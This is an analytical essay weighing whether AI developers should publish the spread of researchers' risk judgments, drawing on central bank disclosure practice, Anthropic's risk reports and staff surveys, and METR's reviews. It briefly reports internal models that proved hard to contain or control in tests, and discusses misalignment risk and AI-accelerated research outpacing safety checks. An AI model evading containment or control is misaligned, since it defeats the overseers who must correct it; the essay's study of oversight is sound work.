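# Should AI developers publish the spread of their researchers' risk judgments?

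## What central banks publish about disagreement, and what is proposed for AI developers

Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, write risk reports that assess how likely their own systems are to cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or harm on a similar scale. A risk report gives the company's position, but it does not have to show whether the company's researchers agree with it. One proposal is that developers should also ask staff for their individual judgments and publish the spread, meaning the whole distribution of answers.

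Central banks have faced a similar choice for decades. A committee of experts sets the interest rate, its members often disagree, and the bank must decide how much of that disagreement to publish. Banks have chosen differently, and some changed their rules on a known date, so economists have studied how disclosure affects the committee members and the people who read their views.

### Votes, minutes and transcripts

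A monetary policy committee sets a central bank's main interest rate. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive and tends to slow spending and inflation. The US committee is the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which has twelve voting members. Seven other policymakers join its discussions but do not vote. It meets eight times a year, though Warsh (2026) announced in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* that one meeting in 2027 would deal only with long-run strategy and would probably produce neither a rate vote nor a statement.

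Central banks usually choose between holding the interest rate and moving it by a quarter of a percentage point. In *How Do Central Banks Talk?* (2001), Blinder, Goodhart and colleagues observe that the arguments are usually finely balanced, because nobody can be sure about the future of the economy or even its present state. A split vote is therefore not a sign that something has gone wrong.

A dissent is a vote or stated view against the committee's decision. Dissents are often about the rate. When the FOMC held its rate at 3.75 to 4 percent in October 2026, two of the twelve voters, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, wanted a quarter-point rise, according to Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026). Members also dissent over wording. In its April statement, the Federal Reserve (2026) listed four votes against. Stephen Miran wanted a lower rate, while the other three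 accepted the rate but objected to language hinting that the next move would be a cut. A count of 8–4 would not have distinguished the member who wanted looser policy from the three who thought the committee already sounded too inclined to loosen.

Central banks keep three kinds of records of their meetings. A voting record lists who voted for what. Minutes summarize the discussion, traditionally without names ("some members", "one member"). A transcript gives the actual words, or nearly. The Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts* says that staff produce the transcripts from an audio recording and edit them lightly. Blinder and colleagues doubted that transcripts were worth much, since real discussion looks close to incoherent on paper and an edited version adds little to good minutes. Economists have since found transcripts more useful than that because they show who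 said what.

### Six degrees of disclosure

These records, and a few others, can be ranked roughly from least to most revealing. The Bank of England's November 2025 meeting shows what each step adds. The facts about that meeting come from the Bank's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025).

1. One agreed statement. Outsiders would have learned that the rate stayed at 4% and that it would probably fall gradually if inflation kept easing.
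2. A vote count. The committee split 5–4, so a single changed vote would have cut the rate.
3. An unnamed distribution. On a two-way vote this adds nothing to the count. It adds a good deal when members give numbers, as they do in the Federal Reserve's dot plot, a chart of each policymaker's unnamed projection of future interest rates.
4. Named votes. Governor Andrew Bailey was among the five who voted to hold, and Deputy Governors Sarah Breeden and Dave Ramsden were among the four who wanted a cut to 3.75%.
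5. Named reasoning. Each member signed a paragraph. Bailey wrote that he found the case for weaker inflation more convincing than the case for stronger inflation, expected further cuts, and wanted to wait for more data. Catherine Mann, who cast the same vote, took persistent inflation as her central case.
6. A verbatim transcript, which would show how members argued with one another and whether anyone shifted during the meeting.

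The fifth step adds more to the fourth than it seems to. A reader with only the names would have grouped Bailey with Mann. The paragraphs showed that Bailey, the governor, was close to the minority and the most likely to change his vote. The dissenters also differed among themselves. Swati Dhingra and Alan Taylor thought policy was already much too tight, while Breeden and Ramsden wanted to continue a gradual reduction.

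Attribution, which means publishing a view with its holder's name, begins at the fourth step. The delay before publication can vary at any step. A remark published next week exposes the speaker to a quite different audience from one published in five years, and a bank can combine great detail with a long delay.

### Where five central banks stood in late 2026

The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, was the first of the five to show in its minutes which member had made which argument. Until 2007 the minutes used phrases such as "one member considered". Apel, Blix Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) report in *The effect of increased transparency on an individualistic monetary policy committee* that the minutes have named the speakers since the June 2007 meeting. The minutes came out after about ten days at that time, and now come out after about five working days. Since May 2009 the press release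 announcing the decision has also named dissenters and the policy they preferred.

The Czech National Bank began putting names in its minutes in February 2020. The Bank of England, which already published votes by name, added the signed paragraphs in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, presented them as part of the Bank's response to the Bernanke Review, an outside examination of its forecasting by former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. The practice was still in use in 2026, when a Reuters report in the Miami Herald excerpted the members' individual comments after a 7–2 vote. Apel and colleagues knew of no other central bank that names members in this way.

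The Federal Reserve is harder to classify because it discloses different things at different times. It releases a statement on the day of the decision. In April 2026 the statement named every voter. The June statement opened with the vote count, 12–0 (Federal Reserve, 2026), and the October statement named only the two dissenters. Minutes follow after three weeks and list all votes by name, but they don't attribute the arguments. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15-16, 2026* (2026), for example, appeared on 7 October. Only the transcripts, released after about five years, show who made which argument. The Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?* (2017) justifies this delay as protection for a candid exchange of views. Some transcripts stay closed for six years because the Federal Reserve releases a calendar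 year at a time, as the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* notes. The 2017 page also lists longer delays of eight years at the Bank of England and twenty at the European Central Bank.

The European Central Bank (ECB) is the most secretive of the central banks discussed here. Its president reads out a statement and answers questions. The bank later publishes an account of the discussion, but it does not publish votes, even without names.

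None of these positions is settled, least of all the American one. Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chairman in 2026, set up a task force on communication that covers the projections, minutes and transcripts and is due to make recommendations by the end of the year, according to American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*. *Warsh Signals A New Era For Fed Communication* (2026) reports that he had earlier suggested cutting back on transcripts because publishing them, even after a delay, may make policymakers hold back. Robert Hetzel, formerly of the Richmond Fed, wants transcripts released earlier because he thinks this would make the committee more accountable, as Koroes (2026) reports in *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*. Both could be right, since publishing transcripts may make members easier to judge but less frank.

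### Committees that compromise and committees that vote

The right amount of disclosure for a committee depends partly on how it reaches decisions. Blinder and colleagues distinguish collegial committees from individualistic ones. Members of a collegial committee argue in private, settle on a compromise, and then all defend it. In an individualistic committee, members say what they think and vote accordingly, the majority wins, and nobody expects unanimity. Committees tend to be more collegial when they are small or made up of insiders who work together every day, and more individualistic when they include outside members.

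The Riksbank's board and the Bank of England's committee are individualistic, while the ECB is collegial. The FOMC has traditionally been collegial too, and Alan Greenspan, its chairman from 1987 to 2006, more or less dictated the consensus. This was custom rather than law, and it has been weakening. Apel and colleagues point out that a Federal Reserve governor's dissent in September 2024 was the first by a governor since 2005, and that governors' dissents in 2025 reached their highest level since the late 1990s.

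An individualistic committee can easily disclose disagreement, because members' differences are part of its procedure. A collegial committee has a principled argument against doing so. Blinder and colleagues reprint the ECB's argument that a collective decision is more than a sum of votes, so the collective should answer for it: "Accountability ultimately means bearing the consequences of decisions, not intentions." The ECB also had a more practical worry, that named votes could expose members of its Governing Council to pressure at home, since most of them head national central banks.

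Blinder and colleagues accept the worry about pressure, but argue that a reason to withhold names is not a reason to withhold the overall pattern of votes, a distinction that is important for AI developers. They concede that publishing votes without names may lead journalists to guess who cast them, but consider this a minor problem. They also see a drawback to withholding the pattern. A collegial bank has to justify its decisions, so it tends to give the winning arguments more weight than the uncertainty warrants, and outsiders cannot correct for this without a vote count.

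A central bank can keep its votes secret and still have a public quarrel. In September 2019, when the ECB decided to resume buying assets on a large scale, several council members objected in public and the Dutch central bank issued a statement calling the decision disproportionate. Moritz Kraemer, a bank economist, recalled the episode in March 2022 in OMFIF's *How the ECB can improve its communications* and concluded that the ECB should publish its votes and a dot plot of its own. Published votes might not have quieted the dispute, since a member who has lost a recorded vote can still give interviews.

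### The proposal for developers

In the simplest version of the proposal, a developer would put the same questions to all its research staff, including those who build models and those who work on safety, and not only to executives or the people who wrote the risk report. Staff would estimate the probability of a defined catastrophic harm by a stated date, and when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The developer would then publish the spread of answers to each question next to its official assessment, along with how many people it asked and how many replied.

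The spread matters because an average can hide disagreement that outsiders need to know about. Suppose everyone at one company puts the risk at 5%, while at another nine in ten researchers say 1% and the rest say 41%. Both averages are 5%, but an outsider would want to know why a minority at the second company thinks the risk is so much higher than its colleagues do.

This version has no names, so it belongs at the third of the six steps, beside the dot plot. Stronger versions would add written reasons, or the names of researchers willing to be identified. Leaving out names is disputed even at the central banks. Money and Banking's *The Fed's Five Task Forces*, an August 2026 set of recommendations by economists, calls for names on the dots because anonymity prevents anyone from checking whose reading of the economy has proved accurate. Forecasts of timelines could eventually be checked this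 way, but judgments of catastrophic risk mostly could not, because the absence of a catastrophe is consistent with both a 1% forecast and a 20% one.

The comparison with a monetary policy committee is limited because researchers who answer a survey don't decide anything, whereas committee members vote on the interest rate. The company that collects and publishes the researchers' answers also pays their salaries. A developer that presents its view in a single risk report resembles a collegial committee, but most of its staff took no part in the compromise behind it. The ECB's argument that members should stand behind a decision they made together is therefore weaker for these staff. Anonymity may be easier to protect among several hundred respondents than among nine committee members, unless someone breaks the results down by team.

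Supporters could want publication to make the official assessment more credible or to hold the company accountable. If a risk report puts the danger very low and nearly all the researchers independently agree, outsiders have more reason to trust the report than they would on the company's word alone, provided the researchers answered honestly. Accountability requires that someone can act on a gap between the official assessment and what staff think. Publication is useful for this purpose when the researchers' answers differ from the report, and only if someone who sees the difference has some power to question, delay or penalize the company.

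Publishing the spread may not serve both credibility and accountability. A reassuring spread supports credibility but gives a regulator nothing to pursue. An alarming one damages the report's credibility, and may still lead to no accountability if nobody has the authority to respond. Central banks rarely face the second case so starkly, because legislatures can summon their governors and, in most cases, rewrite their mandates.

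Several points need evidence. Do researchers' answers to questions about risk reflect judgments stable enough to be worth publishing? Do people answer differently when they know others will see the results, and does anonymity prevent this? Can outsiders learn anything from the spread that they couldn't learn from the official position, or does visible disagreement mostly make that position harder to understand? If a gap appears, who can act on it, and would a developer that expected this still ask its staff the question?

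## How staff views on AI risk reach the public now

The public already hears a fair amount about how AI researchers view the risk. Developers poll their employees on some subjects, risk reports occasionally reveal an internal disagreement, and staff sign letters, talk to reporters and post under their own names. But if a developer keeps the spread of its researchers' judgments private, the public hears only a sample, made up of people who had a reason and a way to speak. During the ECB's 2019 dispute, outsiders similarly heard from objectors but could not tell how many there were.

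A fair assessment would compare the proposal with the sample of staff views that the public sees now. How misleading that sample is depends on the channel, because each channel attracts different people.

### What employees have told survey-takers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came closest to the proposal in October 2026. For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked Anthropic's employees and a large sample of US adults mostly the same questions. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half the responding staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

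Anthropic ran the staff poll internally from 9 to 12 August and received 1,334 replies from across all departments, according to Park Jeonghwan's Korean summary of the paper, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Without the number of people invited, a reader can't calculate the response rate or tell whether the poll reached nearly everyone or mainly the enthusiasts. The answers are also unweighted, so a recruiter's forecast of a Nobel-level discovery counts for as much in the 91% as a forecast from someone who trains the models. The proposal that developers publish their researchers' risk judgments would need researchers' answers reported separately.

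The US adults could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. That option would be important in a survey about catastrophic risk, because the subject is so uncertain and the share of researchers who feel unable to answer is worth knowing.

However, the poll did not ask about catastrophe. Park lists its five topics as what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how autonomously it will work, how much time it will save, and how easily displaced workers will find new jobs. Anthropic has asked the public about catastrophe. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking...* describes a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov carried out for Anthropic in late 2025. About 27% worried about a rogue AI destroying civilization, the least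 common fear on the list.

One developer's staff survey shows that publishing employees' views on AI timelines, which is half of the proposal, is practical. The company asked its whole workforce questions tied to specific dates, collected the answers in four days, and published results far from what the public expects. To address legal and commercial concerns, it stated several times that the answers were not its plans or its official forecast.

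Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap between staff and the public mainly to different experience with AI. Among staff, 59% said AI cuts the time for a task it suits to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply for a job at an AI company, and a single poll cannot distinguish what staff learned on the job from what they already believed. This self-selection probably explains some of the gap, because the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do and disagreed about the future, where prior beliefs matter most.

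The same objection applied with more force to a survey at Conjecture, a small London AI safety company whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, was already warning publicly about extinction. Maris Sala published the results, based on 23 responses, on the forum LessWrong in 2023 as *Conjecture internal survey*. The median estimate was a 70% chance that humanity would fail to control advanced AI and suffer extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median rose to 80% when the question also covered deliberate misuse of AI. Neither question specified a time frame.

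A company built around a founder's fear of AI tends to hire people who share it, so those medians partly reflect Conjecture's hiring. An outsider would be wrong to treat 70% as the judgment of 23 independent experts. The spread is still informative because it shows disagreement even among staff who were likely to share the founder's fear. The mean answer to the first question was 59%, eleven points below the median, which implies that some employees gave much lower numbers than their colleagues.

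Outsiders can also survey researchers without going through their employers. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, then at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and published the replies as *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. In one of his two questions, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. He recorded affiliations, so readers could see some of the answers grouped by organization.

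Only 44 people replied to Bensinger's survey, and their answers ranged from a few percent to over 90%. They were split among several organizations, so each had a handful of replies, too few to describe any one developer and few enough that colleagues might guess who wrote what. A developer can reach far more of its own staff than Bensinger could, but it also controls which questions they see and whether the results are published, which it can't do with an independent survey.

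### The argument behind Anthropic's August rating

Risk reports reveal less about individuals than surveys do, but they address the risks in question. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk of its models sabotaging important work as "very low but not negligible". In August it raised the corresponding rating, now for "misalignment in high-stakes settings", to "low". Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model's own processing pushes it towards conduct a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

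February's category included innocent mistakes by a model in a high-stakes situation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that August's category excluded honest mistakes. The rating rose even though the definition became narrower, at least in this respect.

The August document also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model acknowledged its conflict of interest and called the section candid and largely faithful. It also made three criticisms, including that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the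 incidents most informative about alignment. The review disclosed that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides.

This is an unusual disclosure, and Anthropic deserves some credit for printing it, but it is less informative than the vote count a central bank might publish. The disclosure shows that some senior people wanted to raise the rating and others did not. It doesn't show how many took each side, whether anyone wanted to go beyond "low", or what researchers outside the discussion thought. Mowshowitz, judging from outside the company, leaned towards "medium", and the public cannot find out how many of Anthropic's safety researchers would have agreed with him.

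The missing judgments probably affected the rating. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it had chosen "low" because of increased uncertainty. That choice depended on how much weight particular people gave to their doubts, which readers can't reconstruct from the evidence in the document.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also describes likelihoods in words. Two of its main claims are that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely", and that any resulting catastrophe is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Two researchers could both accept "low" while one has 0.1% in mind and the other 3%, and neither they nor outsiders would see the disagreement. Mowshowitz complained that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. On a different threat, the acceleration of research by AI, Anthropic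 admitted that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". A lack of consensus could mean estimates of 5% and 10%, or of 1% and 60%.

Outside review has not so far shown the public how widely a company's researchers share its judgments about risk. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Reviewers who work only from a report can test whether its argument holds together, but they cannot find out how many of the company's researchers believe it.

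The other large developers have published less of this kind. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have public frameworks for managing severe risks, which describe the dangers they look for, the tests they run and the safeguards they intend to apply. These are corporate positions, and none includes a distribution of staff judgments. When developers use staff opinion in safety documents, it tends to be as evidence of what a model can do, as in Anthropic's survey of sixteen employees.

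### Letters

An open letter attracts signatures from people who agree with its request and don't mind being counted. In the largest recent one from inside the industry, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

At least 1,100 people in the industry were concerned enough to sign, so it is hard to dismiss the worry as confined to a few eccentrics. Nearly as many people signed as answered Anthropic's internal poll, although the signatories were spread over several companies.

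The letter is much less useful for estimating what employees who didn't sign think. They might have thought the danger was small, doubted the government could respond sensibly, worried about their manager's reaction, or never seen the letter. Those reasons imply very different beliefs about risk. Signatures are ambiguous too, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% could both reasonably want better tools for slowing down.

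Letting people sign anonymously changes who signs. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Thirteen people are too few to support a statistical conclusion, but the pattern is what one would expect if current employees think they have more to lose than former ones.

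### Leaks

Leaks can reveal staff views that companies would not volunteer. On 24 November 2026 Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, based on more than two dozen sources at the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. It also reported that both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

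OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Both replies concern what the company might do, so they don't help a reader judge how common the worry is among staff.

Two dozen people would be about 2% of the number who answered Anthropic's August poll, even if all of them had worked at Anthropic. That alone doesn't discredit the story, because a well-placed source can describe colleagues' opinions as well as their own. But sources choose to talk, and worried researchers have more reason to. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and 100 of them think the newest model is too dangerous to release. If one in five of the worried researchers speaks to a reporter and one in fifty of the rest does, the reporter hears from 20 worried researchers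 and 18 others. More than half of the reporter's sources would be worried, compared with 10% of the company's researchers.

Public statements could also understate staff concern, because employees with the most serious information may be under the tightest confidentiality rules, and a company's press office can choose less worried colleagues to speak. Readers can't reliably correct for the two opposing biases because they don't know how large either one is.

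Anthropic's August report covered events up to 15 July, and the leak appeared more than four months later. The employees who spoke to Axios may have disagreed with the "low" rating from the start, or they may have accepted it in August and changed their minds after seeing newer models. Disagreement from the start would suggest that the official assessment misjudged the evidence, while a later change of mind would suggest only that it went out of date. These problems call for different responses, and a dated staff survey alongside each risk report would help tell them apart.

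### Researchers who speak under their own names

Some current and former staff publicly estimate the probability of a bad outcome. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an Axios event in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told The New York Times in June 2024 that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%.

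A risk report assesses the models a developer has now, while Amodei and Kokotajlo were talking about the whole future of AI, including systems that nobody has built. A gap between figures like theirs and a rating of "low" therefore doesn't usually mean that the company is hiding something. A person can consistently hold that today's models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that future models have a one in four chance of going badly wrong. Most personal estimates that reach the public also cover future systems, so they are poor evidence of whether staff agree with the official rating.

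The people who give public estimates of AI risk are also not typical of AI developers' staff. Chief executives can speak freely within the limits that investors and lawyers set, and former employees no longer have to please a manager. Researchers who still work on the models and hold unremarkable opinions have little reason to share them publicly and some reason to keep quiet.

Staff have not always been free to speak even after leaving a company. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees risked losing vested equity if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI then abandoned the practice. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, relays a critic's allegation that Anthropic had put concealed non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and retreated only after OpenAI was criticized. An Anthropic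 cofounder had described the agreements as ambiguous, but the critic cited former employees who said the clauses were explicit. Whatever the exact wording, agreements like these keep former employees' criticism, but not their praise, from reaching the public.

### What outsiders have asked for, and what the law requires

Campaigners for openness have mostly not asked for staff surveys. *A Right to Warn* calls on companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against people who raise concerns about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body. These measures would protect individuals who decide to speak, but would not reveal what the silent majority believes.

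After the August risk report, The Next Web called for an external review and for some account of the incident that Anthropic had redacted. Mowshowitz also wanted an external review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request one but had not. A review would give the public a second opinion on Anthropic's reasoning, and an account of the incident would give the public more evidence, but neither would show how opinion is distributed inside the company.

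The main laws on advanced AI leave staff views private too. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release new frontier models, summaries of their risk assessments. It protects employees who report serious dangers, but does not require developers to ask researchers for their own estimates or to publish them. The act defines catastrophic risk by specific thresholds, including death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident. Anthropic uses the term more loosely in its risk reports, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and addresses the statutory definition in separate documents. A staff survey would need to use one of these definitions for its results to be comparable with an official assessment.

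The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the AI Act, mentions anonymous staff surveys as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk. These surveys ask whether employees feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. A developer could do very well on both questions without learning or disclosing how dangerous its employees think its models are.

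## What a survey of staff risk judgments measures

A published spread could show outsiders what a developer's researchers believe, if the right people answer and all understand the question in the same way. It could serve as evidence of how dangerous the models are only if those people are also correct, or at least better informed than everyone else.

Anthropic's survey of sixteen employees in early 2026 is the closest existing case. The company used their answers to support an official risk rating, and an outside reviewer later saw the questions.

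### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model with that ability might speed up AI development so much that the company's safety checks could not keep pace.

Automated tests no longer settled the question, because Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the document published at release to describe a model's abilities and hazards, that its decision rested "primarily" on an internal survey. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This time Anthropic deliberately included technical staff from general research channels and infrastructure roles.

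The key question was whether three months of work on the tools around the model had a better than 50% chance of turning it into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already replace such a researcher.

Anthropic then contacted all five who had not said "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic said that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or judged the model less capable on reflection. The system card reported a final result of 0 of 16. In the February risk report, Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

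Anthropic was fairly open about how weak this evidence was. It published the first answers as well as the final count, called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model", and wrote an additional safety assessment as a precaution. But it had not decided in advance how many "yes" answers would cross the threshold, so five out of sixteen could have supported either conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, responded "Yikes" to basing the decision on a staff survey, though he agreed with releasing the model under its existing safeguards.

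### METR's review

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed this part of the risk report after Anthropic showed it the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. In May it published two versions of its review, one on the report as it stood and one assuming Anthropic would make certain corrections. In the original version, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". One of the five people contacted again had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it doesn't show what the person thought about the actual threshold. METR preferred to say that, after the follow-up, fifteen participants put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

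The updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), drops that objection but keeps several about the survey's design. The most damaging is that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Anthropic would still have reported 0 of 16 if all sixteen had put the chance at 40%.

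METR also doubted that the respondents were calibrated, meaning that their estimates would match what happens. In a trial it ran in early 2025, software developers overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. METR especially doubted that employees could judge how much three months of engineering might improve a model they had barely used.

It classed three further problems as minor:

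- The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and a table in it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could nudge people towards reassuring answers.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think it had pressed them hard, but saw only summaries of the conversations.
- Sixteen people is a small sample.

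The selective follow-up seems to be more than a minor flaw, even if the five felt no pressure to conform. People can misread a question in either direction. Some of the eleven who said "unlikely" may have had a higher threshold in mind than Anthropic intended, and a conversation might have moved them to "likely". Because Anthropic spoke only to the other five, the number reporting higher risk could fall but not rise. Clarifying the question for all sixteen would have avoided this.

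METR recommended that Anthropic survey more staff, use neutral wording, and either add an option such as "<1% chance" or let people enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to describe what access participants had to the model and for how long, and to track evidence that doesn't depend on opinion, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that, after months of public use, there was no credible report that the model had largely automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. The survey did little to establish the conclusion, which METR could accept because it had other evidence to check. There is much less evidence for checking an estimate of the chance that AI eventually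 causes a catastrophe.

### The surveys that followed

Anthropic asked a similar question about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, but reported the results differently in the model's April 2026 system card. One of 18 participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave Mythos Preview a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of further work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as the earlier ones had in February, but it did not hold one this time.

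The initial counts in the two surveys were similar, at five of 16 in February and five of 18 in April. The published count rose from zero to five because Anthropic published the April answers as first given. An outsider comparing only the headline results would have concluded that staff opinion had shifted sharply between the two models.

The survey also became less important to the decision. Anthropic was now asking whether AI had doubled the company's rate of progress. It concluded that AI had not, relying mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying its safety policy, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. In a separate poll, technical staff reported an average productivity gain of around fourfold from Mythos Preview. Anthropic argued that progress could still have less than doubled, because research also needs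 computing power, which doesn't grow when researchers work faster. Anthropic itself did the calculation that connected the productivity staff reported to the official finding.

By August, according to Mowshowitz, substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers were saying that AI could replace junior employees within several months. The August risk report also introduced a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. An unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The 85% figure is also a judgment, but a test like this gives outsiders something to compare with staff opinion.

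Anthropic had good reasons to revise its questions as its models improved, but the revisions mean that answers from February, April and August don't form a series. A developer that wanted to show how its researchers' views on risk were changing would have to keep asking the same question even after it had thought of a better one.

### How much sixteen answers can rule out

Suppose that Anthropic had picked its sixteen participants at random from a large staff, and that all sixteen had said "no". If a share *p* of the staff would have said "yes", the chance of getting sixteen "no" answers is (1 − *p*)^16, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%. At the usual 95% confidence, sixteen "no" answers would therefore rule out only shares above about 17%. At a company with 1,000 researchers, up to about 170 could still have thought that the model met the threshold.

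One doubtful answer makes a large difference in a sample this small. If the person who never directly answered had meant "yes", the upper limit would be 26%. If the five original answers were left unchanged, the 95% range for the whole staff would be about 11% to 59%. Lowering the upper limit to 3% would take about 100 randomly chosen people all saying "no", and lowering it to 1% would take about 300.

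These figures make the actual survey look more reliable than it is, because Anthropic chose participants for their mix of roles, not at random. That was a sensible way to hear about different kinds of work, but it means no formula can turn the sixteen answers into an estimate for the whole company.

### The people who don't answer

A developer could eliminate sampling error by asking every researcher, as the proposal suggests, but researchers who don't reply could still skew the result. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive the survey, 400 answer, and 120 of those, or 30%, report a high risk. The true figure for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 600 shares that view, to 72%, if all of them do.

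The gap between the two limits equals the share of researchers who didn't answer. With an 80% response rate and the same 30% of respondents reporting a high risk, the range would narrow to between 24% and 44%. The size of the company doesn't affect the gap, so 4,000 replies from 10,000 researchers leave the same 60-point gap as 400 from 1,000.

The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, and the people running a survey can sometimes show why. AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish on AI, wrote to around 20,000 of them in 2023 and heard back from 15% of those it contacted. With a response rate that low, worst-case limits are nearly useless. AI Impacts' *FAQ* offers other evidence that worried researchers did not dominate the results. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of the people who answered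 any question finished the survey, so few can have quit on discovering that it covered human extinction. The median estimate of extinction or similar was also 5% both for respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines and for the whole group.

That last comparison is the most persuasive, because people who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to fill in a survey to promote a view about it. A developer could make similar comparisons, since it knows which teams its non-respondents work in and how long they have been there. But it would struggle to keep the topic quiet, because colleagues would discuss the survey on its first morning. Anyone who thought the subject silly, or the answer too dangerous to write down, would then know the topic before deciding whether to respond.

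Even a survey's response rate depends on who counts as a respondent. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reported a rate of 7.6% for a survey sent to 99,516 people, while AI Impacts put the rate at 4%. The first figure counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. The second matches the 4,260 whose answers the study used. Unless it published the counts, a developer could make its response rate look almost twice as high by including everyone who started the survey.

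### Similar questions with different answers

AI Impacts tests the effect of wording by randomly giving respondents different versions of a question. The results for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control were fairly stable. In 2023, three of four versions had a median of 5%, and the fourth, which specified humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause, had a median of 10%. That is odd, because a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. People tend to round to 5% or 10%, so a fairly small change in the answers can move the median from one to the other. A reader who saw only one version would not know that the median had varied.

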